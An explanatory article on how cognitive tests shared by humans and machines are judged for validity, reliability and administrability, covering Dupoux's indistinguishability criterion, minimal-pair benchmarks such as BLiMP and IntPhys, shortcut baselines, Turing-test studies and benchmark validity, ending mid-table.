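# Validity, reliability and administrability in cognitive tests shared by humans and machines

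## What a shared human-machine benchmark is and how its tests are chosen

A shared human-machine benchmark is a set of cognitive tests that both people and computer programs take, so that researchers can compare their results quantitatively. The tests come mostly from experimental psychology, and include tasks such as judging whether a sentence is acceptable or deciding whether two sounds are the same. Psychologists have given such tasks to adults and children for decades, and now also give them to machines, sometimes to find out whether a learning program is a good model of how people learn, and sometimes to describe how closely an AI system's behaviour resembles human behaviour. In *CogBattery*, for example, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 laboratory tasks to 54 language models and compared each model with human data from each task's source study.

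An ordinary AI benchmark scores a system against an answer key, which may not reflect how people answer. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that many evaluations of "human-like" performance contain no human data, and that people who answered items from several common benchmarks often disagreed with the official labels. A system with a perfect score would answer those disputed items differently from most people.

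### The trouble with earlier yardsticks

The criteria of validity, reliability and administrability come from the study of infants. In *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence*, Emmanuel Dupoux (2018) proposed to "reverse engineer" language learning by building a system that takes in roughly what an infant hears and sees, and learns what an infant learns. He wanted it to explain how learning starts, given that the parts of language seem to depend on each other. For example, a child seems to need pairs of words such as "light" and "right" to discover that English separates "l" from "r", but needs the sounds to recognise those words. He also wanted it to explain why infants learn the meanings of some common words before they have finished learning the consonants and vowels, and why the timetable varies little even though some children hear over ten times as much speech as others.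 Babies start to babble between about 6 and 10 months. Dupoux points out that if the starting age depended on the amount of speech they heard, some would start at 6 months and others at 5 years.

Researchers agreed that a model of language acquisition needs a criterion of success, but they proposed too many. Dupoux counted nine in MacWhinney (1978), a different nine in Berwick (1985), six in Pinker (1987), three in Yang (2002) and two in Frank and colleagues (2010). The lists mixed requirements for the model's input, its final knowledge, the course of its learning and the plausibility of its mechanisms, so a model could do well on one list and badly on another.

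Formal learning theorists had a cleaner standard, learnability in the limit, which goes back to Gold (1967). A learner succeeds if its grammar becomes equivalent to the target grammar after some finite time, but that time could be a million years. Equivalence is also a problem to check. Two grammars are weakly equivalent when they generate the same sentences, and no algorithm can determine this for every pair of context-free grammars, a standard class of rule systems. It is also often unclear what grammar a neural network has learned.

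Engineers took the more practical approach of scoring their systems against a gold standard from human adults. This standard suits the end state of learning but not the stages before it. Programs that look for words in running speech tend to join frequent pairs, producing "readit" for "read it", which counts as an error against an adult standard. In an experiment that Dupoux describes, Ngon and colleagues (2013) played frequent false words of this kind to eleven-month-olds. The infants preferred them to rare ones and did not tell them apart from real words of the same frequency. Scoring a model against the adult standard would therefore penalise it for behaving like a child of that age.

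### Cognitive indistinguishability

Dupoux replaces all these criteria with one. A human and a machine take the same chosen set of cognitive tests, and they count as cognitively indistinguishable on that set if their scores overlap numerically. The human can be any age, so the standard changes with development. If nine-month-olds get 60% of the items right, a model of nine-month-olds that gets 100% does not meet the standard.

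Numerical overlap with human results is a stricter standard than reproducing the direction of a human effect, which psychologists often count as success. Hou's team found that language models met only the weaker standard on the n-back task, in which a participant watches a sequence and responds whenever an item matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. A lure is an item that matches at the wrong distance. The models, like people, respond to lures more than to control items, but they raise far more false alarms than people do on ordinary items that match nothing.

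The definition contains no statistical rule for deciding when results overlap. A larger gap, which Dupoux himself acknowledged, is that it shifts the problem from choosing a criterion to choosing the tests. He thought this worthwhile because it rules out favouring a model merely because it seems plausible or uses neurons, and gives people who disagree tests they can run. The choice of tests matters because almost any program will be indistinguishable from a person on a few easy tests, while probably none will be if enough measurements are taken. Dupoux left open whether the tests should record choices, reaction times or brain responses, and whether they should cover abilities at the edge of language, such as recognising an accent or an emotion.

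The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system: what it computes, by which procedure, and in what physical machinery. Dupoux placed his benchmark at the top level, arguing that to answer his two puzzles one needs to know only what the learner knows about its language at each point in development. A Bayesian ideal learner, which updates probabilities by the optimal rule, and an artificial neural network can therefore both be indistinguishable from the same child if they have acquired the same information as the child.

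Many psychologists would also want a model of the child to be biologically plausible. Dupoux replied that nobody yet knows enough to enforce this. Some programs for finding words use Gibbs sampling, which in theory needs infinitely many steps and so looks impossible for a brain, yet a version that stops early works reasonably well. He was willing to add tests of the lower levels once good ones existed. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had taken a stronger position on machine intelligence in general. They did not care whether a system that performed well across a wide range of environments used a clever algorithm or a gigantic look-up table.

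Evidence from AI agents indicates how much the top level leaves out. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) compared people with agents on 30 short tasks. The agents scored close to the human level on many of them, but measures of how the behaviour unfolded separated agents from people better than the scores did. Equal scores therefore can't be read as evidence of equal processes, though this doesn't undermine Dupoux's question about what a learner has acquired.

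### The three conditions on a test

A test is valid if it measures the construct under study, meaning the ability or state the researcher is interested in, and not something else. Dupoux required validity in theory (the construct must be well defined) and in practice (the scores must respond to it). He doubted that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, met either requirement. His example of a valid design is a test of word order in which the listener hears "the dog eats the cat" and a scrambled version, "the eats dog the cat". Both use the same five words, so a listener who accepts only the normal sentence cannot be relying on vocabulary. A good measuring procedure does not make a test valid. *Designing and evaluating tasks to measure individual differences in experimental psychology* (2024) gives the example of a hypothetical test in which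 people copy out a printed text by hand. Researchers could standardise it and score it very consistently, but it would still not measure intelligence.

Dupoux defines reliability as a good signal-to-noise ratio. Researchers can estimate it in people from the agreement between different people or between two sessions with the same people, and in machines by retraining the same learner from different starting values. Dupoux gives the example of grammaticality judgments, in which speakers say whether a sentence is acceptable, and cites a finding that online experiments replicate 97% of the judgments printed in textbooks. Infant tests are much less reliable, and reliable tests are generally harder to build for younger children.

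A test is administrable if adults, children and computers can all take it. For example, to test whether an utterance sounds well formed, a researcher can simply ask an adult. With a nine-month-old, the researcher plays well-formed and ill-formed speech and measures which one holds the infant's attention longer. A language model is trained to optimise its own objective, so the researcher has to write a task interface, a function that turns the model's internal states into a response. In this case, the interface might return the probability that the model assigns to the utterance. Dupoux added that giving the test must not compromise its validity, so the adult's instructions, the infant's apparatus and the machine's interface must not hint at the desired answer.

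Dupoux presented validity and reliability as standard practice in psychometrics, the measurement of differences between people, and in psychophysics, the measurement of responses to controlled stimuli. He added administrability himself, though Legg and Hutter had already pointed out a related problem: nobody can explain to an animal, or to many machines, what its goal is. An experimenter can use rewards to guide the test-taker, but then a low score may mean either that it could not solve the task or that it never worked out what the task was.

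Legg and Hutter also adopted several requirements from human intelligence testing. A person who retakes the test soon afterwards should get about the same score. Short tests give more variable scores, and long ones cost more to run. The tester can introduce bias; a purely written test removes that risk, but then nobody may notice that the test-taker has poor eyesight. A valid test should also predict something beyond itself, such as later academic performance. To compare proposals for measuring machine intelligence, they listed twelve desirable properties: valid, informative, wide in range, general, dynamic (sensitive to learning), unbiased, fundamental, formal, objective, fully defined, universal and practical. The list has no separate entry for reliability. "Universal" means free of any human-centred standard, whereas Dupoux's benchmark is deliberately human-centred.

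The criteria for choosing tests depend on the benchmark's purpose. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* required its 30 tasks to cover a broad range with little overlap, to have an established research literature, and to last at most ten trials and under a minute. The tasks had to be short because the battery was meant to take about as long as a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to screen out bots. A ten-trial limit makes a test easy to give but, by Legg and Hutter's reasoning, makes each person's score noisier.

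### Two ideas of noise

Psychometricians and psychophysicists both value reliability, but they disagree about what counts as noise. Cronbach (1957) described the split behind this disagreement in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*. Experimenters change the conditions and measure the effect, treating differences between individuals as "error variance". Correlational psychologists study those differences and treat variation in the treatment as error. Psychophysics developed within the experimental tradition. Clark, Birch-Hurst and colleagues (2022) explain in *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* that a vision scientist who wants to describe the "standard observer" treats the sample average as the signal and differences between observers as noise, while a researcher who studies individual differences treats those differences as the signal.

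Psychophysicists also look for noise inside a single observer. In signal detection theory, every presentation of a stimulus produces an internal response that varies at random, and *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?* describes the standard index of detectability, d′, as a signal-to-noise ratio. In the simplest case,

d′ = (mean response with the signal − mean response without it) / standard deviation of the response.

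A faint light that raises the average response by one standard deviation has a d′ of 1. One way to estimate the internal noise is to show a person the same items twice, as *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* does for the task of telling words from non-words. Because the items are identical both times, they cannot explain any change in the person's answers.

Psychometricians start from a model of the score:

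observed score = true score + error.

If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances add up, and reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores:

reliability = true variance / observed variance = true variance / (true variance + error variance).

Reliability lies between 0 (all noise) and 1 (no noise). Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, gives an example from reaction times, where the same 30 milliseconds of noise is large if people differ by 5 milliseconds and small if they differ by 200. If these figures are standard deviations, the reliabilities are about 0.03 and 0.98.

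So reliability in this sense describes a test in a particular population. Krajcsi notes that it can be lower among university students than among all people of their age, because students resemble each other more. The same caution must apply when a test is used with both adults and infants, and even more when it is used with machines. Twenty copies of a network that differ only in their random starting weights may have nearly the same ability, and then reliability will be close to zero however precisely we measure each copy.

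Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, showed that the two traditions can want opposite things from a task. To an experimenter, a reliable effect is one that nearly always replicates. The Stroop effect, the delay in naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, replicated in every attempt in one large multi-laboratory project. To a correlational psychologist, a reliable measure is one that ranks people consistently, and it needs people who differ. Take two invented tasks with the same average effect of 60 milliseconds and the same error:

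| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true effects (ms) | 10 | 40 |
| Standard deviation of error (ms) | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of observed effects (ms) | 22.4 | 44.7 |
| Average effect / observed standard deviation | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Reliability | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Task A will show its effect in a small sample, but it is nearly useless for ranking people. Task B ranks people well but needs a larger sample to establish its effect.

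Dupoux's phrase "signal to noise ratio" covers both meanings, and his examples do not separate them. The 97% figure concerns whether effects replicate, not whether the same sentences would rank speakers consistently. Which meaning matters depends on the claim. A robust average may be enough to find out what nine-month-olds know as a group, but finding out why children with very different amounts of input develop at a similar pace requires dependable scores for each child, which infant research often lacks. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* describes a study that tested whether infants' preference for baby talk predicted their later vocabulary. It found no relation, but the preference measure was so unreliable that the result is hard to interpret.

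Reliability in the psychometric sense can still matter when only groups are compared. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that poor reliability also shrinks the measured differences between groups, and a comparison of humans with machines is a comparison of groups. Under Dupoux's criterion, a noisy enough test will therefore make almost any machine look indistinguishable from a child, because noise spreads out the scores and makes them overlap more.

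## Building test items that isolate one ability

A test-taker can get an item right for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. A program that has learned no grammar, for example, may still pick the grammatical sentence from a pair because that sentence is shorter or uses more common words. To make items valid, researchers therefore try to make the right and wrong options differ only in the property being studied.

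### Minimal pairs in grammar

Two items that differ only in this way form a minimal pair. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) explains that linguists use the term for two words that differ in meaning and in only one sound, which shows that the language treats the two sounds as distinct. Dupoux's "light" and "right" are an example.

*BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs, and each set tests one grammatical contrast. A typical pair is "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A language model passes the item if it assigns the first sentence a higher probability than the second. People take the same test as a forced choice between the two sentences.

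Linguists wrote a template for each set, and a program filled the slots from a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries. The two sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary entries and differ in at most one. In the example, a test-taker therefore cannot identify the grammatical sentence by its length, or by the rarity of "casseroles" or "Kayla", since both words appear in both sentences. Plausibility should not help either. The templates sometimes produce odd sentences such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but the ungrammatical partner is just as odd.

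A program could still get this item right by a shortcut. "Disgust" is more common than "disgusts", so a program that always favours the more common word will choose correctly without using the subject. A program that counts neighbouring words may choose correctly if "casseroles disgust" is more frequent in its data than "casseroles disgusts". The words after the critical one can also affect the result. Warstadt and colleagues give the example of "The cats are numerous", which a model may rate as more probable than "The cats is numerous" only because "are numerous" is a much more common phrase than "is numerous".

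*FreqBLiMP* (2026) regenerated all 67 sets in three frequency bands to examine the influence of word frequency. It replaced only nouns, verbs and adjectives, and checked each inflected form separately, so "walks" and "walked" count as different words.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, gave a formal reason for comparing sentences in pairs. They treat the probability of a sentence as the product of two things: how likely anyone is to express that message, and whether the speaker makes a grammatical slip while doing so. If m is the message and ε the small probability of a slip, then approximately

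log P(grammatical sentence) = log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) = log P(m) + log ε + constant.

Subtracting one line from the other removes the message and leaves only the effect of the grammatical error, but only if both sentences express nearly the same message. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, yet a good model of English might assign the second a higher probability, because people say far more about "him" than about anyone called Cordelia. In English and Chinese benchmarks, Hu and colleagues found that the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair are positively correlated, as the formula predicts. The correlation was generally weaker when the sentences differed more in meaning.

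### Four films from the same frames

*IntPhys 2019* (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018) extended the minimal pair to sets of four films about everyday physics. It borrowed a method from infant research called violation of expectation, in which researchers infer knowledge from greater surprise at impossible events than at possible ones. They usually measure an infant's surprise by how long it looks. A program taking the test must give every film a plausibility score.

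In the simplest films, a screen rises in front of some objects and then drops. At its highest point, the screen hides the objects completely, so the frame at that moment doesn't show how many there are. The researchers made two beginnings, one with one object and one with two, and two endings with the same numbers. Joining each beginning to each ending gives four films. Two show possible events, in which the number of objects stays the same, and two show impossible events, in which it changes from one to two or from two to one.

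The two possible films contain exactly the same frames as the two impossible ones. If a program scores beginnings and endings separately and adds the results, f(beginning) + g(ending), both sets of films total f(1) + g(1) + f(2) + g(2). To give the possible films a higher total, a program has to relate the ending to the beginning. A single grammatical pair doesn't guarantee this kind of comparison, because the correct and incorrect sentences contain different verb forms. Adding "This casserole disgusts Kayla" and "This casserole disgust Kayla" to the earlier pair would guarantee it, since the two correct sentences would then contain the same words as the two incorrect ones.

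IntPhys has a separate block of films for each of three principles: object permanence (things do not pop in and out of existence), shape constancy, and continuity (things do not jump from one place to another). Within each block the difficulty varies in three ways:

- The change happens in plain view or behind a screen.
- The objects stay still, move and break the rule once, or move and break it twice.
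- The scene involves one, two or three objects.

This gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 scenarios. The double violations prevent a shortcut that the matched frames still allow, which is comparing the number of objects at the start and end. In these films an object vanishes and then returns, so the two counts are equal despite the violations.

A program then rendered each scenario 200 times for the test, giving 3,600 films per block. It randomly varied the shapes, textures, distances, paths, screen movements and camera positions, so a test-taker cannot succeed by watching only one part of the picture or one moment. The 15,000 training films show only possible events, but they include the objects and screens used in the test, so a low plausibility score cannot be due simply to an unfamiliar object.

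### Relative and absolute error

Riochet and colleagues defined two scores. The relative error compares films only within their own set:

L_R = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ Σ_j P(Pos_i^j) < Σ_j P(Imp_i^j) ]

N is the number of sets, P is the plausibility score, and Pos_i^j and Imp_i^j are the possible and impossible films of set i. The bracket counts as 1 if the impossible films have the higher total and 0 otherwise. The absolute error pools the films from all sets:

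L_A = 1 − AUC

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen possible film scores higher than a randomly chosen impossible one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an error of about 0.5 on both measures.

A program can pass the first test and fail the second. Imagine one that does respond to violations, but also gives lower scores to crowded scenes because it predicts them badly:

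| Film | Score before penalty | Penalty for violation | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 object, then 1 (possible) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 objects, then 2 (possible) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 object, then 2 (impossible) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 2 objects, then 1 (impossible) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The possible films total 1.20 and the impossible ones 0.90, so the relative error is 0. The absolute error uses four comparisons, each between a possible and an impossible film. The first possible film scores higher in both of its comparisons and the second scores lower in both, so the AUC and the absolute error are both 0.5, which is chance level.

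The perfect relative score is evidence that violations lower this program's plausibility scores when other differences between the films are balanced. It does not show that the program could tell from a single film whether the event was possible. A low absolute error would support that claim, but a high one does not show that a program missed the violations, because differences between scenes may have affected its scores more.

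Riochet and colleagues found the same gap in neural networks they trained to predict where objects would appear in later frames. One network had a relative error of 9% and an absolute error of 33% when an object appeared or vanished in plain view, but both errors were close to 50% when the change happened behind a screen. The graded difficulty suggests that the network did worse on hidden changes because it predicted only five frames ahead, and the screen usually hid the objects for longer. However, a version that predicted 35 frames ahead did no better on the hidden changes.

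Later video tests, including IntPhys 2, have kept the matched design, and some score each pair more strictly. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes one such test, Minimal Video Pairs, in which test-takers answer the same question about two similar videos that require opposite answers, and get credit only if both answers are right. A test-taker who always gives the same answer gets half the videos right but none of the pairs. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that the best models scored 40.2% on this benchmark, compared with 92.9% for people and 25% for guessing.

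*The Flip Test* (2026) applies the idea to video generators. It gives them two starting frames that should lead to opposite outcomes, for instance on a seesaw. In simulated pairs, the frames differ only in the physical quantity that decides the outcome. On these pairs, the generators produced the same outcome for both frames 89% of the time, and all of them did worse than chance.

### How people did on the films

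Riochet and colleagues also tested 540 online participants. Each saw eight examples of possible scenes and then rated 40 randomly chosen films from 1 (most implausible) to 6 (most plausible). The instructions warned them that some films showed events that could not happen, but did not say what kind. Two people saw each film. The average error rates were:

| Principle | Change visible | Change behind a screen |
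|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 18% | 30% |
| Shape constancy | 22% | 30% |
| Continuity | 28% | 47% |

With two viewers per film, each block has 7,200 ratings, which is enough for these averages but too few to identify individual faulty films. The participants rated films one at a time, which is closer to the absolute test than to the relative one. On visible permanence films, the network above therefore compares poorly with them. Its absolute error of 33% is clearly worse than the human 18%, although its relative error is only 9%.

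The hidden continuity films are the hardest to interpret. People made errors on 39% of those with still objects, 51% of those with one violation and 52% of those with two. The last two figures are about chance level. To spot a violation, a viewer has to work out where a hidden object should be at each moment, and Riochet and colleagues attribute the errors to limits of attention. Inattentive participants or unclear films may also have contributed, because people got 28% wrong even when the objects were in plain view. The errors can hardly mean that adults think objects jump from place to place, since studies the researchers cite found that infants already expect continuous paths at two to four months.

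These films can still test whether a machine tracks hidden objects correctly, because the laws of physics determine the right answer. They are not a valid test of what people know about continuity. They also cannot establish cognitive indistinguishability, because people and the networks both performed at chance on them. Riochet and colleagues suggest using human performance as a second reference besides physics, especially for models of human perception. That makes sense only where people do better than chance, since otherwise there is no human pattern for a model to match.

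### Objections to minimal pairs

Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, doubt that the oddness of BLiMP's sentences cancels out. They cite a finding by Sprouse and colleagues (2018) that implausible content may affect people's judgments of form even in a forced choice. If a strange scene makes an agreement error harder to notice, the item will measure something besides grammar even when both sentences are equally strange. In the formula above, the effect of a slip would then depend on the message. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend the LI-Adger dataset, whose 519 sentence types come from a linguistics journal and a textbook. Each type has eight plausible sentences that linguists wrote by hand.

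Some of BLiMP's labels are doubtful too. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, re-examined 348 pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and found 19 where at most half the judges chose the sentence labelled correct. In one of these, the sentence labelled correct is "James is pleasant to flee from" and the other is "James is apt to flee from". A model that fails such a pair may be agreeing with people, though the pair is not necessarily invalid, since speakers may differ in dialect or find both sentences borderline.

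Using language models to remove bad pairs creates a new bias. When Tang and Qu had three models choose between the sentences in each pair, each model agreed with the human majority on at least 93.7% of BLiMP pairs. But the models caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose labels people had rejected, while a single human judge caught 47%. They also flagged good pairs that other language models tend to fail. In BLiMP and a Quebec French benchmark, ten open models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the human-supported pairs that the main filter flagged than on the pairs it accepted. Deleting the flagged pairs therefore makes the test easier for machines, so Tang and Qu advise sending those pairs to human judges instead.

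Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026), in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, point out that researchers have no reliable child answers to compare with a model's, because young children cannot dependably judge whether a sentence is acceptable. Even on the "wug test", which asks for forms of invented words, children do not reliably give correct plurals until first grade, although they learn the plural rule by the age of two.

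One proposal is to build test items from what children say. Researchers took recorded conversations of 12 children aged two to three, found the places where a child had said "the" or "a" before a noun, and had 45 language models choose between the two words after the same dialogue. The children met two standards: they combined both words with nouns as freely as a general rule would predict, and they switched between them in conversation much as adults do. No model trained on a comparable amount of language met both standards, though two trained on far more did.

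In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) defend using adult scores as the reference. They argue that children process syntax like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. This is a reasonable defence for models of five-year-olds, but using adult scores for a model of a two-year-old brings back the adult gold standard that Dupoux wanted to replace.

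Another objection, from Leivada and colleagues (2024), is that people can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a pair to compare is unlike a person. They argue that if probability revealed grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Hu and colleagues tested this by pooling the sentences from several benchmarks. No measure based on probability achieved an AUC above 0.75, although the same models got about 80% of the minimal pairs right. As with IntPhys, the models did well within matched sets and much worse across them. Hu and colleagues reply that their formula predicts this, because once the sentences are no longer paired, differences between messages affect probability much more than an error does.

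Some models can also judge whether a single sentence is grammatical when asked. An earlier study using 80 sentences had found that models tend to answer "yes" to everything. *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) retested models on the same sentences. When given the question that human participants had seen, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 matched the official labels better than people did, while two older models stayed near chance.

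The objection is strongest when researchers compare people's judgments of single sentences with a machine's choices between pairs. It is weaker for BLiMP, where people and machines are given the same choice, but a good score there supports only the relative claim that the test-taker is sensitive to the contrast when the rest of the sentence is held constant.

### Shortcut baselines

Even careful designers overlook shortcuts, so researchers also check for them by experiment. They build a program that can use a suspected shortcut but lacks the ability being tested, and give it the test. If the program scores above chance, some items can be solved without the ability, but a score at chance rules out only that shortcut.

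Warstadt and colleagues ran a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, on the BLiMP benchmark. It got 61.2% of the items right, against 81.5% for the neural network GPT-2 and 50% for guessing, and they concluded that counting neighbouring words is probably not enough to solve the benchmark. The 5-gram model's score varies widely between sets of items, however. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues note that in four of the six sets on subject-verb agreement, the subject stands right next to the verb, and the 5-gram model does nearly as well as the neural networks. In the other two sets, another noun comes between them, as in "The sisters of Cheryl bake", and the model scores far below chance. Of the six, only these two sets can show that a model has learned more than local patterns. Even in these, a model could succeed by matching the verb to the first noun, because the correct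 noun always comes first.

The critics exploited loopholes of this kind with simple hand-written rules, one for each set. They also examined Zorro, a benchmark modelled on BLiMP with a vocabulary suited to models trained on speech to children. In one Zorro set, the rule "choose the sentence whose third-last word is *the*" picks the right sentence every time. Overall, the rules scored 93.97% on Zorro and 84.35% on BLiMP, the latter not far below the 88.6% scored by individual human judges.

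These figures show that high scores are possible without any knowledge of sentence structure, but not that language models get their scores this way, since the critics knew the answers when they wrote the rules. A baseline that learns from ordinary text is more informative. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two 5-gram models, one on words and one on parts of speech, using the same speech to children that BabyBERTa, a small neural network, had learned from. On 11 of Zorro's 23 sets, at least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa, though BabyBERTa's overall score of 78.9% was well above the word model's 63.4%.

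Video tests need different baselines. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) lists programs that receive only the question text, only a single frame, or the frames in shuffled order. If one of these programs succeeds, the question did not require watching events unfold. *Video-Index* (2026) audited 115 benchmarks with shortcut attacks, using up to 300 questions from each. Such checks matter most where the designers could not match the frames the way IntPhys does.

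When a simple baseline matches the model under study, the test items may still be sound. On the LI-Adger sentences, a model that uses only three words at a time did about as well as the BabyBERTa networks, after a correction for sentence length and word frequency. All of them did much worse than people, so the tie may mean that the networks had learned little of the grammar these sentences test.

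## Checking that a score means the same in people and machines

Well-matched items prevent some shortcuts, but researchers also have to compare a test's scores with other evidence afterwards. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the ability it is meant to measure. That evidence always comes from a particular group of test-takers. A written vocabulary test that works well in adults measures mostly reading skill in six-year-olds, and programs differ from adults far more than six-year-olds do.

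### The Turing test as a counterexample

Dupoux had two objections to the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. First, he argued that "thinking" is a loose everyday notion, so it is unclear what the scores should depend on. Second, he distrusted the results because simple programs fool people. His example was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that matches patterns in what the user types and replies from templates. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) found that ELIZA passed as human in 22% of its conversations, compared with 20% for the best version of the language model GPT-3.5.

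A stricter design gives a clearer picture. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had each interrogator chat with a person and a program at the same time and then pick the person. If interrogators guess, the program wins half the games. Some of the models received only basic instructions and background, while others were also told to play a persona, an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The programs won this share of their games:

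| Program | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | not tested |

ELIZA's results weaken Dupoux's second objection, because people usually recognize it as a machine when they can compare it directly with a human. The other results support his doubts about the construct. GPT-4.5 doubled its win rate when it played the persona, but a line about slang would not make it twice as good at thinking. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, although it is far more capable.

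The interrogators mostly looked for something other than intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Those who picked a witness because it did not know something were right unusually often, and some chose ELIZA because they thought it was too rude to be an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human. On that reading, a program can beat real people, as GPT-4.5 did with a win rate of 73%. Strictly speaking, that rate means it was not indistinguishable from them.

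Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test* with GPT-4-Turbo, an older model. In 37 games without a time limit, only one participant mistook it for the human. They suspect that short time limits explain the successes elsewhere. The longer games above hint at this. Among participants from the same online recruitment service, LLaMa-3.1 won 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the fifteen-minute ones, though the difference could be chance. The model and its instructions may matter as much as the time limit.

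The result also depends on the judges. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, which has much less training data than English. Of 36 final judgments, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Judges who relied on language cues were wrong more often than right, typically because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. With so few games, the judges may have been somewhat better than chance, but their favourite cue was plainly unreliable.

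When judges can't tell a machine's answers from human ones, either the answers are alike or the judges have missed the difference. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Beyond pass or fail*. They collected written answers to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, and showed judges pairs of answers, one human and one machine. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation distinguished GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 92% accuracy. People did much worse, with a d′ (where 0 means guessing) of 0.77 when they had to find the machine's answer and 0.27 when they had to find the human one. GPT-5, as a judge, reached about 2 on both tasks.

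Most people missed the difference, which lay largely in typing errors and punctuation. These have little to do with understanding a story about deception. A machine may therefore pass a Turing test because the judges are poor, or fail because it types too neatly. Dupoux's remark about simple programs no longer holds for well-controlled versions of the test, but his conclusion that the test is not a valid measure of thinking is better supported now than when he wrote it.

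### Convergent and discriminant validity

When the construct is clear, researchers can check whether a test measures it by comparing its scores with scores on other tests. The scores should correlate with those on tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and correlate less with those on tests of different constructs (discriminant validity). Campbell and Fiske (1959) combined the two checks by measuring several constructs with several methods each and correlating all the scores with one another.

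In the invented example below, researchers measure grammar and vocabulary, each with one forced-choice test and one free-answer test that an examiner marks. They give all four tests to a group of people and a group of language models. A correlation of 1 means that two tests rank the test-takers in exactly the same order, and a correlation of 0 means that the scores are unrelated.

| Pair of tests | What the pair shares | People | Models |
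|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (choice) and grammar (free) | construct | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Vocabulary (choice) and vocabulary (free) | construct | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Grammar (choice) and vocabulary (choice) | format | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Grammar (free) and vocabulary (free) | format | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Grammar (choice) and vocabulary (free) | neither | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Grammar (free) and vocabulary (choice) | neither | 0.20 | 0.15 |

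In people, the tests pass both checks. Someone who is good at grammar in one format tends to be good at it in the other, and the format matters little. The models' scores mostly reflect how well a model handles multiple choice or writing free answers, rather than the ability being tested. The items are identical in the two columns and the evidence from people is sound, but it would mislead anyone who used it to interpret the models' scores.

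These checks have limits even within one group. Two tests of the same construct may correlate weakly because one is noisy, or strongly because the same shortcut works on both. Tests of different constructs may correlate strongly even if neither is faulty, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

The models' column is invented, but real benchmarks give similar results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen were meant to measure capabilities such as reasoning, knowledge and summarization, and 39 to measure aspects of safety such as bias, privacy and the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers grouped benchmarks meant to measure roughly the same thing, ranked the models on each benchmark and correlated the rankings. They dropped four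 benchmarks because the models scored too much alike and four because answer formatting distorted the results, which left 48.

Convergence was good for capabilities but poor for safety. Rankings on two benchmarks for bias, or two for refusal, often had a correlation near or below zero. That may mean that some of the benchmarks are bad, or that "bias" covers several things that need not correlate. Discrimination was poor for capabilities. Except for summarization, benchmarks for different capabilities often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same one.

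Desai and colleagues repeated the comparison with individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them in two ways, giving each model either a single ability for both benchmarks or a separate one for each. If the benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict better. The table gives the gain in AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5:

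| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
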